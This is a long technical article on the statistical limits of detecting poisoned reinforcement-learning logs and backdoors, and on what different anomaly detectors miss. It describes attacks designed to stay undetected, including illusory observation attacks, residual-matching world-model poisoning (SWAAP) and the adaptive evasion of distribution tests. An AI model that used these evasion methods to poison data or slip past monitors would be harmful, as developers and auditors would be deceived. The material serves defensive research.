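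Researchers in likelihood-free hypothesis testing study how much data of each kind such comparisons need. The tester has samples from two candidate distributions and must decide which one produced a new batch. An auditor could create the second sample by applying a known attack to a copy of the reference data. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) puts the smallest workable batch at roughly 1/δ² records, where δ is the total variation distance between the candidates, even if the tester knows both distributions exactly. In the reward example, δ is 1% of 0.04, or 0.0004, so the auditor would need about six million records. At that size, the test on the average would have about 80% power. With a batch well above the minimum, the tester needs fewer samples from the two candidates than it would take to learn their distributions. *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*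 (2023) reports the same trade-off between candidate samples and new ones for neural-network tests on real data.

The two reference samples can differ in size. For data that fall into n categories, *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2026) covers the case of n samples from one candidate and n^(3/4) from the other. Using both samples in full cuts the required batch from about √n to about n^(1/4), or from about 1,000 to about 32 when n is a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This saving assumes the candidates are a fixed distance apart. A log with 1% of its records altered can't be further than 0.01 from an unaltered one, however drastic the alterations, so an auditor will probably need more than 32 records.

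### Fewer records, larger changes

An attacker may prefer to alter only 100 records in a million and change each one more. The average is then a poor test for corruption, because shifting 100 records by two standard deviations moves it by only 0.2 standard errors. The evidence is in the tail of the distribution, where unaltered records are scarce.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse this case. Every record has a score, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the record is honest. Altered records have scores with mean μ and the same spread. To see what happens as N grows, they tie the poisoning rate and the shift to N:

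ε = N^(−β), μ = √(2q log N)

A larger β means rarer poison and a larger q means a stronger shift. The best test succeeds if q exceeds a boundary that the statistician Yuri Ingster had derived:

β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾

(1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

Above the boundary, both error rates of the best test shrink to zero as N grows. Below it, the two error rates of any test add up to 1, which is no better than guessing.

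Finding the altered records takes a larger shift than detecting that some exist. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, show that an auditor can find most of the altered records if q exceeds β, and all of them without false alarms if q exceeds (1 + √(1 − β))². For 100 altered records in a million, β is ⅔. Detecting the corruption then takes a shift of 2.1 standard deviations, finding most of the altered records takes 4.3, and finding all of them without false alarms takes 8.3.

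| Altered records in a million | Shift needed to detect poison | Shift needed to find most of it | Shift needed to find all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | about 1 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | about 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.5 |

For 1,000 or more altered records, the formula gives a detection boundary of zero. Jin and Ke explain that this means the smallest detectable shift is tiny compared with √(log N), not that every shift is detectable. For these rows, the table therefore gives the shift that moves the average by one standard error. The last column rises because every altered record has to score higher than all the unaltered ones, and with more altered records, it is more likely that one will score low by chance.

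Between the first two boundaries, an auditor can tell that the log contains altered records but not which ones they are. Jin and Ke count mistakes as altered records missed plus unaltered records flagged. Below the second boundary, even the best possible rule makes about as many mistakes as flagging nothing.

A million records are too few for these boundaries to be sharp. An honest log has on average 88 scores above 3.75, with a standard deviation of about nine. Altering 100 records with a shift of 2.1 adds only about five more, so counting those scores would detect the poison about 14% of the time. An honest log has on average three or four scores above 4.5, and altering 100 records with a shift of 3 adds nearly seven. Rejecting any log with eight or more catches 79% of poisoned logs and about 2% of honest ones. At this shift, the best rule for single records would flag about six altered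 records and two honest ones, and miss the other 94 altered records. At a shift of 4.3, the same rule finds half of the altered records and also flags about nine honest ones. For a log of this size, the range of shifts in which one can detect poison but not find most of it therefore starts nearer 3 than 2.

Those counts depended on a good choice of cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on a shift that the auditor doesn't know. Higher criticism, a test based on an idea of John Tukey's, tries a whole range of them. Tukey told of a young researcher who ran 250 tests and was pleased to find 11 results significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin make the same comparison at every significance level α up to some maximum, often ½, and keep the largest discrepancy:

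HC = max over α of √N × (share of records significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

In the limit of large N, this test provably detects corruption whenever any test can, without requiring the poisoning rate or the shift as inputs. Checking only the highest score works equally well when fewer than about N^(1/4) records are altered (about 32 when N is one million), but it is weaker when more are.

In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores with 1,000 of them shifted by 2. In 100 repetitions, the contaminated sets had clearly higher HC values than the uncontaminated ones. Counting the scores above 3 shows why. About 1,350 unaltered scores exceed 3, and about 160 altered ones add an excess of more than four standard errors. This would not help anyone clean the log, however, because only about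 one in ten of the records above 3 is altered, and 84% of the altered records score below 3.

In practice, the weak point is the assumed distribution of honest scores. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations 0.135% of the time. If the true figure for honest records were 0.15%, an honest log would have about the same excess of high scores as the poisoned one. Donoho and Jin's review describes such mismatches as frequent in gene-expression data, and handles them by re-centring and rescaling the scores with their own average and spread. On a poisoned log, re-centring would remove the shift in the average that exposed the 5% attack on rewards.

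Heavy-tailed noise makes detection harder. Donoho and Jin derive a different boundary for double-exponential noise. For 100 altered records in a million, it is about 3.3 standard deviations instead of 2.1. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the theory to general distributions and shows that higher criticism remains optimal for many of them. Its boundary depends on the log-likelihood ratio at a suitable point in the honest distribution, so detectability depends on how much more likely an extreme value is under the attack than without it.

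A logged transition also contains many numbers, whereas higher criticism requires one p-value per record. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) extends the theory to several dimensions but leaves open whether higher criticism can be made optimal there. Neighbouring steps are also dependent, but Jin and Ke show that the detection boundary stays the same if each score depends on only a few others in a known way. The shift is then measured relative to the noise that remains after predicting the score from those others.

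### A change matters relative to the noise

In all these calculations, the size of a change matters only relative to the noise. If the noise in clean records is normal with standard deviation σ, changing a record by c gives its distribution a KL divergence of c²/(2σ²) from that of a clean record. A norm budget limits c without accounting for σ, so it does not by itself determine how detectable the change is.

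Zhou and colleagues limit the change in each entry of a state to less than 5% of the state's largest entry. If the largest entry is a joint speed of 10 radians per second, every entry may change by almost 0.5. The joint speed might become 10.5, which is unremarkable. A torso tilt of 0.02 radians, about one degree from upright, might become 0.52, which means that the robot is leaning over by about 30 degrees. If the noise in the two readings has standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.01, a change of 0.5 is one standard deviation for the joint speed and 50 for the tilt. At a 5% false positive rate, the best test would detect 26% of the altered speeds and practically all of the altered tilts.

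The contrast is even greater when the dynamics are nearly deterministic. A simulator may compute each next state from the state and action by a fixed rule, with no noise apart from rounding. An auditor who can run the same simulator will notice a logged speed that is wrong in the fourth decimal place, even if it is the only altered record in a million. The shift of 0.05 in the noisy rewards was about 500 times as large, and the best test caught only 6% of it. (The auditor does need the simulator, or something equally exact. A learned model with a typical error of 0.01 would hide the altered speed.)

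Large changes, however, can leave the distribution unchanged. If an attacker swaps the rewards of two records with the same state and action, each reward may change by several standard deviations, but the log still contains the same rewards for that state and action. The swap is also harmless, because a learner that averages the rewards gets the same average.

### Attacks that limit divergence instead of size

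Franzmeyer and colleagues look for attacks that are both large and harmful but leave the distribution almost unchanged. Their attacker doesn't touch the training data. The victim is a trained agent in operation, and at each step the attacker replaces what the agent observes. An illusory attack solves this problem:

minimise the victim's expected return, subject to KL(ρ₀ ‖ ρ₁) ≤ κ

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of whole runs, observations and actions together, that the victim experiences without an attack, and ρ₁ is the distribution under attack. The limit κ is the maximum allowed divergence between the two. (Franzmeyer and colleagues call it ε, but it is not a poisoning rate.) If κ is zero and the attacker still changes something, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

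Their smallest example lasts one step. The world starts in state A with probability ⅓ and in state B with probability ⅔, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the victim's expected return from 1 to 0, but the victim then observes A two-thirds of the time, and a few dozen rounds would be enough to detect the attack. A perfect illusory attack always misreports A and misreports B half of the time. The victim then observes A with probability ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, as it would without an attack, although two-thirds of the reports are false. Its expected return falls to ⅙ rather than 0, so the attacker does less damage in exchange for being undetectable.

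For simulated robots, the perfect attack begins by showing the victim a mirror image of the true starting state, which is as plausible as the original because the starting states are symmetrically distributed. The attacker then runs a second copy of the simulator from that false start, feeds it the victim's actions and shows the victim the resulting observations. Every observation obeys the laws of motion, but it describes the second simulation rather than the robot the victim is controlling.

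Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on four tasks against a detector that learns the dynamics from honest runs. They tuned it to flag about 3% of honest episodes. For comparison, they also tested SA-MDP, an earlier attack that limits the size of each change but not its detectability. Each cell in the table gives the victim's average return and the share of episodes flagged. The sizes are limits on the change at each step, for observations scaled by their largest absolute value.

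| Task | No attack | SA-MDP, size 0.05 | Learned illusory attack, size 0.2 | Perfect illusory attack, size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189, 3.2% | −797, 76% | −980, 3.6% | −1205, 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500, 3.2% | 9, 81% | 11, 3.7% | 30, 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2595, 3.1% | −1571, 100% | −241, 0% | 6, 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958, 2.8% | 144, 87% | −261, 1.6% | 679, 3.1% |

The conventional attack had the smallest size limit in the table, yet the detector caught it in at least three-quarters of episodes because its changes are inconsistent with the dynamics at step after step, and the evidence accumulates over a run. The perfect attack had a limit 20 times as large, but its detection rates match the false alarm rate, as they should in theory. It ruined the victim's performance on three of the tasks but reduced the Hopper agent's return by only 29%.

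The results for the learned attacks are less conclusive. Franzmeyer and colleagues controlled the divergence exactly only in the one-step world. For the other tasks, they penalised the squared gap between each false observation and the one the dynamics predict from the previous false observation, and they adjusted the permitted amount to the detector's sensitivity on each task. The low detection rates therefore show that the attack evaded this detector, but not that the divergence was small. On HalfCheetah, the attacked episodes looked too normal. The detector should have raised about 31 false alarms in 1,000 honest episodes but raised none under attack, so somebody counting alarms could have noticed their absence.

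Ten graduate students also watched short videos of the two simpler tasks and marked those that looked different from an unattacked introductory video. They marked 34% of the unattacked videos, 32% of those with a learned illusory attack and 81% of those with the conventional attack. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest ability to spot illusory attacks.

None of this carries over directly to logs. An illusory attack harms an agent with a sound policy by showing it a situation other than the one it is in. An offline learner can go wrong only through the records it trains on, which the auditor can also see. If an attack left the distribution of logs unchanged, the learner would arrive at bad policies no more often than it does from clean logs. Training an agent on a log and scoring the agent is a test of that log, so the bound R − F ≤ TV applies. If training fails on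 2% of clean logs and 90% of poisoned ones, the distributions of clean and poisoned logs are at least 0.88 apart in total variation. An attack that consistently makes an otherwise reliable learner fail is therefore detectable, at least by an auditor who knows the distribution of clean logs. The bound applies to whole logs, though, so the auditor may still be unable to tell which records caused the failure.

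## Why can some poisoned datasets not be told from honest ones?

The tests so far compare a log with a known distribution of honest records, or with a clean sample from it. An auditor who has neither can only check whether some plausible environment could have produced the log without an attacker. If one could, but an attacker could also have produced the same log by tampering with data from a different environment, no calculation on the log can tell the two cases apart.

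### One log, two environments

Zhang and colleagues, whose ε-contamination budget lets an attacker replace any εN transitions, prove that such pairs of environments exist however the log was collected. Their argument starts by counting. With S states and A actions there are SA state–action pairs. Their shares of the log add up to 1, so at least one pair has a share of 1/(SA) or less. An attacker who spends the whole budget on that pair raises its local poisoning rate to at least

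εN / (N/SA) = SA × ε

If a log has a million records and ε = 0.1%, an attacker may alter 1,000 of them. If the records are spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, each pair has 10,000, so the attacker can falsify 10% of one pair's rewards. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that 5,500 of this pair's rewards are 1, an average of 0.55, while a second action in the same state averages 0.50. The log may be honest, and the first action better. But the same log could also arise if the first action really averages 0.45, its honest records contained 4,500 ones, and an attacker changed 1,000 zeros to ones, in which case the second action is better.

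A learner loses 0.05 per step if it treats a poisoned log as honest or an honest log as poisoned. Over 100 steps, either mistake loses 5 points out of about 50. Tossing a coin to decide how to treat the log halves the worst expected loss to 0.025 per step. No rule does better, because the expected losses in the two cases always add up to 0.05.

Any detector produces the same output in both cases, so its chance of catching the poison equals its false alarm rate. It can't pick out the altered records either, because the 1,000 false records are identical to the 4,500 true ones. A larger log doesn't help if the attacker can still alter 0.1% of it. The test on the average reward gained power as the log grew only because the auditor knew what the average should have been.

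The attacker also has to imitate the randomness of honest rewards. Altering each zero with a probability of about 18% makes the rewards look like honest draws with an average of 0.55. This takes about 1,000 alterations, give or take 30, so a budget of 1,000 is enough only about half the time, while a budget of 1,100 is nearly always enough.

In their formal proof, Zhang and colleagues use an attack that hides a good action instead of promoting a bad one. The agent moves down a tree of states and can stay in a state with good rewards. In the first environment, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability SAε/2, and all others give 0. The second environment adds a better action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability SAε, at the state-action pair that appears least often in the log. The attacker sets all of that pair's logged rewards to 0. With probability at least ¼, the attacker's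 budget is large enough to do this, and the log then fits both environments equally well. Any learner loses at least SAε/4 per step in one of them, for about half or more of the H steps in a run, so the total loss is of order SA × H × ε.

The proof has a small gap: if the least-logged pair moves the agent to another state, the agent can collect that pair's reward only once per run. Choosing the least-logged pair from those that keep the agent in place would close the gap. Those pairs make up at least half of the total, so the bound would shrink by a factor of about two.

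The result holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and knows only how often each pair appears in the log. It also holds for any logging scheme the collector picks in advance. The collector does best by logging every pair equally often, but most real logs are far from even. In the example, a pair with 0.1% of the log instead of 1% would have just 1,000 records, and the attacker could falsify all of them.

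### Beyond tables of states and actions

A robot's readings are continuous, so almost no two records share a state–action pair and the learner has to generalise. For this case, Zhang and colleagues use a linear MDP, in which the expected reward and the next-state probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. The unavoidable loss becomes d × H × ε, and a table of SA state–action pairs is the special case d = SA. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.1%, the loss is of the same order as the largest total reward, so no useful worst-case guarantee is possible.

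This contrasts with older results in robust statistics, where the error in estimating a single average need not grow with the number of dimensions. A reinforcement learner has to estimate many averages from one pool of records, and the attacker can concentrate on one of them.

For a neural network, d has no obvious meaning. Ye and Yang use a coverage constant C instead, which satisfies

average over the log of (f − f′)² ≥ C × (largest difference between f and f′)²

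for any two value functions f and f′ that the learner can represent. When C is small, two value functions can agree on nearly the whole log and still disagree badly somewhere. If ζ is the cumulative corruption over n trajectories, they prove that no learner can guarantee a loss below the order of ζ/(nC), even if it knows ζ.

The paper proves this lower bound only for linear MDPs, where C is at most about 1/d and the bound becomes dζ/n. For general function classes, it gives an algorithm whose loss from corruption is of order ζ/(nC), but doesn't prove that no algorithm can do better. Applying the impossibility result to neural networks is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because a more flexible function class gives an attacker more ways to make poisoned data look honest.

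### An attack of unknown size

The bounds above apply even to a learner that is given the attacker's budget. Zhang and colleagues' second result concerns a learner that has no information about whether an attack took place. Suppose a log of a million records covers two actions. The first has 10,000 records, all with a reward of 1, and the second has 990,000 records with an average reward of 0.5. Either the first action always gives a reward of 1, or it always gives 0 and an attacker with a budget of 1% rewrote all its records.

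A learner that finds the best action on every large enough clean log must choose the first action here, since the log may be clean. If the log is poisoned, that choice loses 0.5 every time. More generally, if the first action makes up a fraction p of the log, with p at least ε, the attacker can raise its average from ½ − ε/(2p) to ½ + ε/(2p), and this learner loses ε/(2p). A learner that rejects rarely logged actions avoids this loss but gives up the same amount when the log is clean, however many records the log has.

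Without good coverage of every action, no learner can be reliable on both clean and poisoned logs, even when the log covers the best action very well. If the log is poisoned, the best action is the second one, which has 99% of the records.

Setting a detection threshold involves the same choice. A strict auditor might delete the first action's records because their rewards look too good for such a rarely tried action, and a lenient one would keep them. The records should be deleted if the log was poisoned and kept if it is honest, but the log is the same in both cases, so it can't show which threshold is right. An auditor who thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of this attack and a 95% chance of an honest log should still hold those odds after reading it. Keeping the records then loses 0.025 per choice on average, and deleting them loses 0.475. If the wrong action in the poisoned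 case also broke the robot, making that loss 20 times as large, deleting them would be slightly better. Flagging the top 1% of scores also involves an assumption about ε, which the auditor may not notice.

A limit on ε from outside the log makes the threshold calculable. An auditor might know, for example, that an untrusted supplier contributed only 0.01% of the records. For rewards between 0 and 1, the most an attacker can shift a pair's average is roughly ε divided by the pair's share of the log:

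| Pair's share of the log | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

An entry of 1 means that the attacker can replace the whole average. In the earlier example, with averages of 0.55 and 0.50 and a share of 1% for each pair, the first action is certainly at least as good as the second if ε is no more than 0.05% (ignoring chance variation). If the attacker can alter only a fixed number of records, the largest possible shift shrinks as the log grows. With a limit of 1,000 records, it falls from 0.1 in a log of a million to 0.01 in a log of ten million.

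Good coverage has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues show that when the data covers every direction in the feature space by at least ξ, a learner can limit its loss to the order of ε/ξ, times factors that depend on the horizon and the noise, without taking ε or ξ as inputs. The loss still doesn't vanish with more data, and the guarantee gives no useful limit if ε exceeds ξ. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends this work to several agents and assumes coverage of at least 5ε for one of its estimates. Even if the learner doesn't need ε, its owner needs some upper limit on ε to know whether the guarantee applies.

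### Backdoors that resemble natural features

The two-environment argument concerns the value of an action. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about triggers, using image classifiers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the result tended to label other pictures as cats when the hat was added to them. The altered pictures are plausible and their labels are correct, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag them and not an ordinary photograph of a cat in a hat.

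In their other example, which involves no poisoning, adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball" because of how that class looks in the original data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have counterparts in models trained on clean data.

A robot's log could be just as ambiguous. Suppose the walking robot brakes hard whenever its speed reaches 1.80 metres per second, and these steps have good rewards in the log. An attacker may have planted the pattern, or the engineers may have wanted a speed limit. Both could produce the same records, which would be adversarial only if an attacker had planted them.

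Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, backdoor examples are indistinguishable from natural features. They support this with examples, not a theorem, and their example of cats wearing hats doesn't show that every trigger can blend in so well. But the conclusion helps in examining defences, because each must assume something that an attacker could violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside a trained network, and attackers who know this can design triggers that don't produce one. Others assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of a hat. A third group assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model on clean ones, but it can when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

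Certified defences assume that each useful feature in the clean data appears in more examples than the attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many features that a model needs are rare. Rarely logged state–action pairs pose the same problem, since they can have fewer honest records than the attacker can alter.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with some feature, such as its margin in favour of their labels, when exactly k other examples with that feature were in the training set. The strength of the feature is

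strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much one more example helps. A working backdoor needs g to climb from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with all of them, so its strength must be large somewhere along the way. If a natural feature were stronger still, an attacker could use that one without altering anything.

To test this, they trained 100,000 small classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, another image collection, for each of eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the images. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of images (20% for one attack) and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76% before the removal and between 83% and 85% after it. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points.

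The assumption failed in one attack, which poisoned 5% of the images. Half of the poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this, but an auditor who didn't know which images were poisoned might not have noticed it. The method also removes its top 10% from any dataset, clean or not, so it does not determine whether an attack took place.

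### When even the clean distribution is not enough

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, supply a theorem on universal detectors, which have to work against any attack. Their auditor sees the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly, but not the distribution of the altered records. If there are infinitely many possible records, then for every detector there is some combination of clean distribution and attack against which it does no better than guessing. If there are K possible records, a universal detector with error probability α needs roughly

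N ≥ √(βK × ln(1/(2α)))

where the total variation distance between honest and altered records is at least 1 − β. A small β means that the two kinds hardly overlap, which ought to make detection easy.

If honest records are spread evenly over an enormous number of possible values, an attacker can draw only from a secret thousandth of them, and every altered record will still be a typical honest value. The auditor can detect the attack only when values start to repeat more often than they would in honest data. The previous section's tests avoided this difficulty because they assumed something about the attack, such as that it raises rewards.

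With β = 0.001 and α = 10%, the formula requires about 10⁹ records for a standard table of census data and more than 10⁹⁰⁰ for small greyscale images of digits. For the walking robot, whose transitions contain six numbers, it gives 40 million records if each number can take 1,000 values. That figure is probably far too pessimistic for a real robot, because the theorem allows any clean distribution, whereas physics rules out most combinations of the six numbers. The theorem also doesn't require the attack to do harm. Training and scoring an agent still exposes an attack that ruins ordinary performance, but not a backdoor.

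An adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works, can exploit what it ignores. In a small demonstration, Pichler and colleagues attacked a detector that reduces each labelled record to a single number and compares the distribution of those numbers with that of clean data. They replaced about half of 150 records with mislabelled ones, shifted so that the numbers kept their usual distribution. This moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to flag the data as poisoned.

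### Evidence that breaks the tie

These results all describe the worst case, in which the auditor has no evidence outside the log that favours one explanation. Often a little outside evidence is enough. In the example with averages of 0.55 and 0.45, about 270 clean records of the disputed pair would identify the true average, with a 5% chance of error whichever it is. The pair makes up 1% of the data, so a general reference set would need about 27,000 records to contain that many. In the example where the first action is rewarded always or never, one clean record of that action settles the question, and 300 clean transitions have a 95% chance of including one. These numbers are small because the auditor knows which two explanations to compare. A universal detector has to work without that information, and under the bound from Pichler and colleagues, no amount of clean data makes up for its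 absence.

Knowing about the attack helps in the same way. Pichler and colleagues show that if the possible attacks are limited enough for a detector to learn from clean samples how to recognise them, then with enough of those samples it does almost as well as one given the exact clean and poisoned distributions.

New trials can settle the matter even if the attacker is still active. Zhang and colleagues point out that their second example depends on the first action being rare in the log. Suppose the robot's owner tries each action 1,000 times and the attacker again falsifies 1% of the records. The attacker can then alter 20 rewards, which moves the first action's average by at most 0.02, so the owner could easily tell an average of 0.02 from one of 0.98. Collecting more data with the old controller wouldn't help, because the first action would still make up only 1% of the records.

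Known rules can rule out one of the environments. An auditor can recompute the walking robot's reward from its new speed and find any reward that an attacker changed without also changing the speed. To avoid this check, the attacker would have to falsify the speed too, and the false speed would have to agree with the next record and with the physics. The physics also limits which actions could have led to the logged next state, even if the auditor doesn't know the original controller.

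Assumptions about structure help less directly, by letting records of one situation count as evidence about another. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies environments in which only s of the d features matter. Its bound on the loss from corruption contains √s where an earlier bound had √d. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, this makes the bound about 32 times smaller, but the estimator behind it is impractical to compute in general. It also helps if the attacker can alter only certain fields. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) uses one estimator that tolerates altered inputs but requires strong coverage, and another that works with weaker coverage if the inputs are clean.

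Published attacks vary in how closely their poisoned data resembles honest data. The smallest reward attacks that Ma and colleagues computed can be almost indistinguishable from honest data, because shifting all of a state-action pair's rewards by the same amount produces data like that from an environment where the pair has a higher reward. The backdoor records that Gong and colleagues planted are clearly distinguishable because their velocity readings are identical.

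## What does each kind of anomaly detector see, and what does it miss?

Counting repeated values would expose the backdoor records that Gong and colleagues planted, but a range check would not, because the two checks use different information from the same file. More elaborate detectors also differ in the information they use, so the easiest way to predict what one will miss is to look at what its score depends on.

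### One column at a time

A range filter flags any record with a value outside a set percentile range for its column, such as the 0.5th to the 99.5th. It catches a reward of minus one million or a torso height of 1.70 metres. It misses any value that is common on its own, such as the median velocities and 75th-percentile rewards of Gong and colleagues, or the 95th-percentile trigger in *CS-GBA*.

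Its limits also have to be wide. HalfCheetah's state has 17 readings and its action has six, so a full transition, with its reward and next state, contains 41 numbers. If each column independently flagged 1% of clean records, the filter would flag 34% of them. To keep the total at 1%, each column can flag only about 0.025%. For normally distributed readings, that puts the limits about 3.7 standard deviations either side of the mean, so an attacker can change a reading substantially without being flagged.

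### Several columns together

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the average, taking into account how the columns vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the record, μ the mean of the honest data and Σ its covariance matrix. For two features that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their means and have correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

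Suppose an attacker sets the walking robot's height to its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean if heights are normally distributed. The robot's speed stays at its mean, and the correlation between the two is 0.95. (Its sign makes no difference here.) Then

d² = 1.645² / (1 − 0.95²) = 2.706 / 0.0975 ≈ 28

If the two features are jointly normal, the share of honest records at least this far out is exp(−d²/2), or about one in a million. The range filter passes the record because 5% of honest heights are greater. An honest record with the same height and the usual speed for that height has a squared distance of only 2.7, and about a quarter of honest records have a larger one.

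The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Squared distance of the altered record | Honest records at least as far out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 1 in 14 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.95 | 28 | 1 in a million |
| 0.99 | 136 | Practically none |

Even at 0.95, some altered records would pass, because a record's speed may happen to suit the false height. If the attacker picks records at random and the auditor sets the threshold to flag one honest record in 1,000, about 30% of the altered ones pass. Adding features can also make an altered record stand out less. With 15 more features, unrelated to the first two and at typical values, the squared distance rises from 28 to about 43, but honest records' distances rise too, and about one in 2,000 reaches 43.

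This assumes that the auditor knows the honest mean and covariance. If the auditor estimates them from a log in which 5% of the records carry this trigger, the false records lower the measured correlation from 0.95 to 0.87. The altered record's squared distance then drops from 28 to about 9, a value that one record in 100 would exceed under the fitted distribution. Fitting the covariance to the most tightly packed part of the log reduces this problem, but it also makes unusual honest records look suspect.

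Real data are not normally distributed, which weakens the example further. If the readings follow a heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), about one honest record in 270 is at least as far out as the altered one, or 3,700 in a log of a million. An auditor with reference data can set the threshold using the distances of honest records instead of the normal formula. That gives the right false positive rate, but a threshold that flags one honest record in 1,000 would now miss the altered record.

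The shape of the data can also make a false record look ordinary. As a robot walks, a joint's angle and speed repeatedly trace a loop with an empty middle. A false record placed exactly in the middle has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most ordinary score possible, although the robot never passes through that state. A trigger made of median velocities may well land near such a spot.

An isolation forest doesn't assume any particular shape. It picks a column at random, cuts the data at a random value between the column's smallest and largest, and repeats this on each side until every record is alone. Over many such trees, records in empty regions need fewer cuts than records in crowded ones. The usual score is

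score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts that the record needs and c is the average for a random sample of the same size. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly. Each cut uses a single column, however, so a record that is odd only in combination may need several well-placed cuts before it is alone, and by then many ordinary records are alone as well. A large group of near-identical false records is also hard to split up, which lowers their scores.

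Autoencoders can follow curved shapes such as the loop. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. It learns to do this well for records like those in its training data, so the anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖s − AE(s)‖. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this score against an agent in operation. The attacker has an autoencoder trained on clean states and, while generating a false state, repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error. The resulting state is both harmful and easy to reconstruct. Someone poisoning a log could do the same with an autoencoder trained on that log.

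How the auditor combines the errors also matters. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) flags an observation when its largest error in any single entry exceeds a threshold. Suppose an autoencoder usually misses each of 17 readings by 0.05, and an attacker raises one of those errors to 0.2. The largest error quadruples, but the Euclidean length of all the errors grows by only about 37%. A threshold on the Euclidean length is more likely to catch an attacker who makes tiny changes to all 17 readings.

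GradCon, the detector that Zhou and colleagues ran on their own attack, uses gradients as well as reconstruction error. *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (2020) introduced it for images. For each input, the detector computes a gradient, which is the direction in which an autoencoder's weights would have to change to reconstruct that input better. During training, a penalty keeps the gradients for normal inputs pointing in similar directions. An input then gets a high anomaly score if it has a large reconstruction error or if its gradient points in an unusual direction.

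This method suits images in which the anomaly is a different kind of object, because the network would need new features to reconstruct it. Zhou and colleagues disguise rare behaviour as common behaviour. An autoencoder trained on the log already reconstructs common behaviour well, so the reconstruction error and the gradient may both look normal.

### Comparing the next state with the physics

A next state can be common in the log and still be wrong for the action that supposedly led to it. To check this, an auditor trains a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and computes the dynamics residual:

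residual = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

For the walking robot's first record, the model might predict (1.19, 2.08). The logged next state is (1.19, 2.10), so the residual is 0.02. If an attacker changes the logged speed to 2.40, the residual rises to 0.32, even if the robot often reaches 2.40 at other times. Errors in the starting state also affect the residual, because the model predicts from that state. False actions are harder to catch, because one step of the wrong torque may hardly change the robot's speed. The residual doesn't use the reward, so checking rewards requires another model or a known rule.

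Small changes can hide behind the model's own error. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* presents an attack, SWAAP, that aims for exactly this. Its victim is a world model, a network that predicts next states so that an agent can plan with it. The developer updates the world model on fresh logs, and the attacker changes some of the next states in those logs. One term of the attack's objective is

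(size of the change − size of the model's error on the true record)²

If the model's prediction misses the true next state by 0.02, an attacker tries to shift the logged next state by about 0.02. The altered record's residual is then between zero, if the shift points straight toward the prediction, and 0.04, if it points directly away. In a space with many dimensions, a shift in an unrelated direction gives a residual of about 0.028. In most learned models, residuals vary by more than that between unaltered records.

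The SWAAP paper measures stealth partly by the average relative residual over the whole log. Within the attack's limits, this average can't change much. If the attack alters 10% of the records and doubles the residual of each, the average rises by about 10%. A detector that examined the largest residuals separately could do better, but it would still have to distinguish residuals caused by the attack from ordinary errors.

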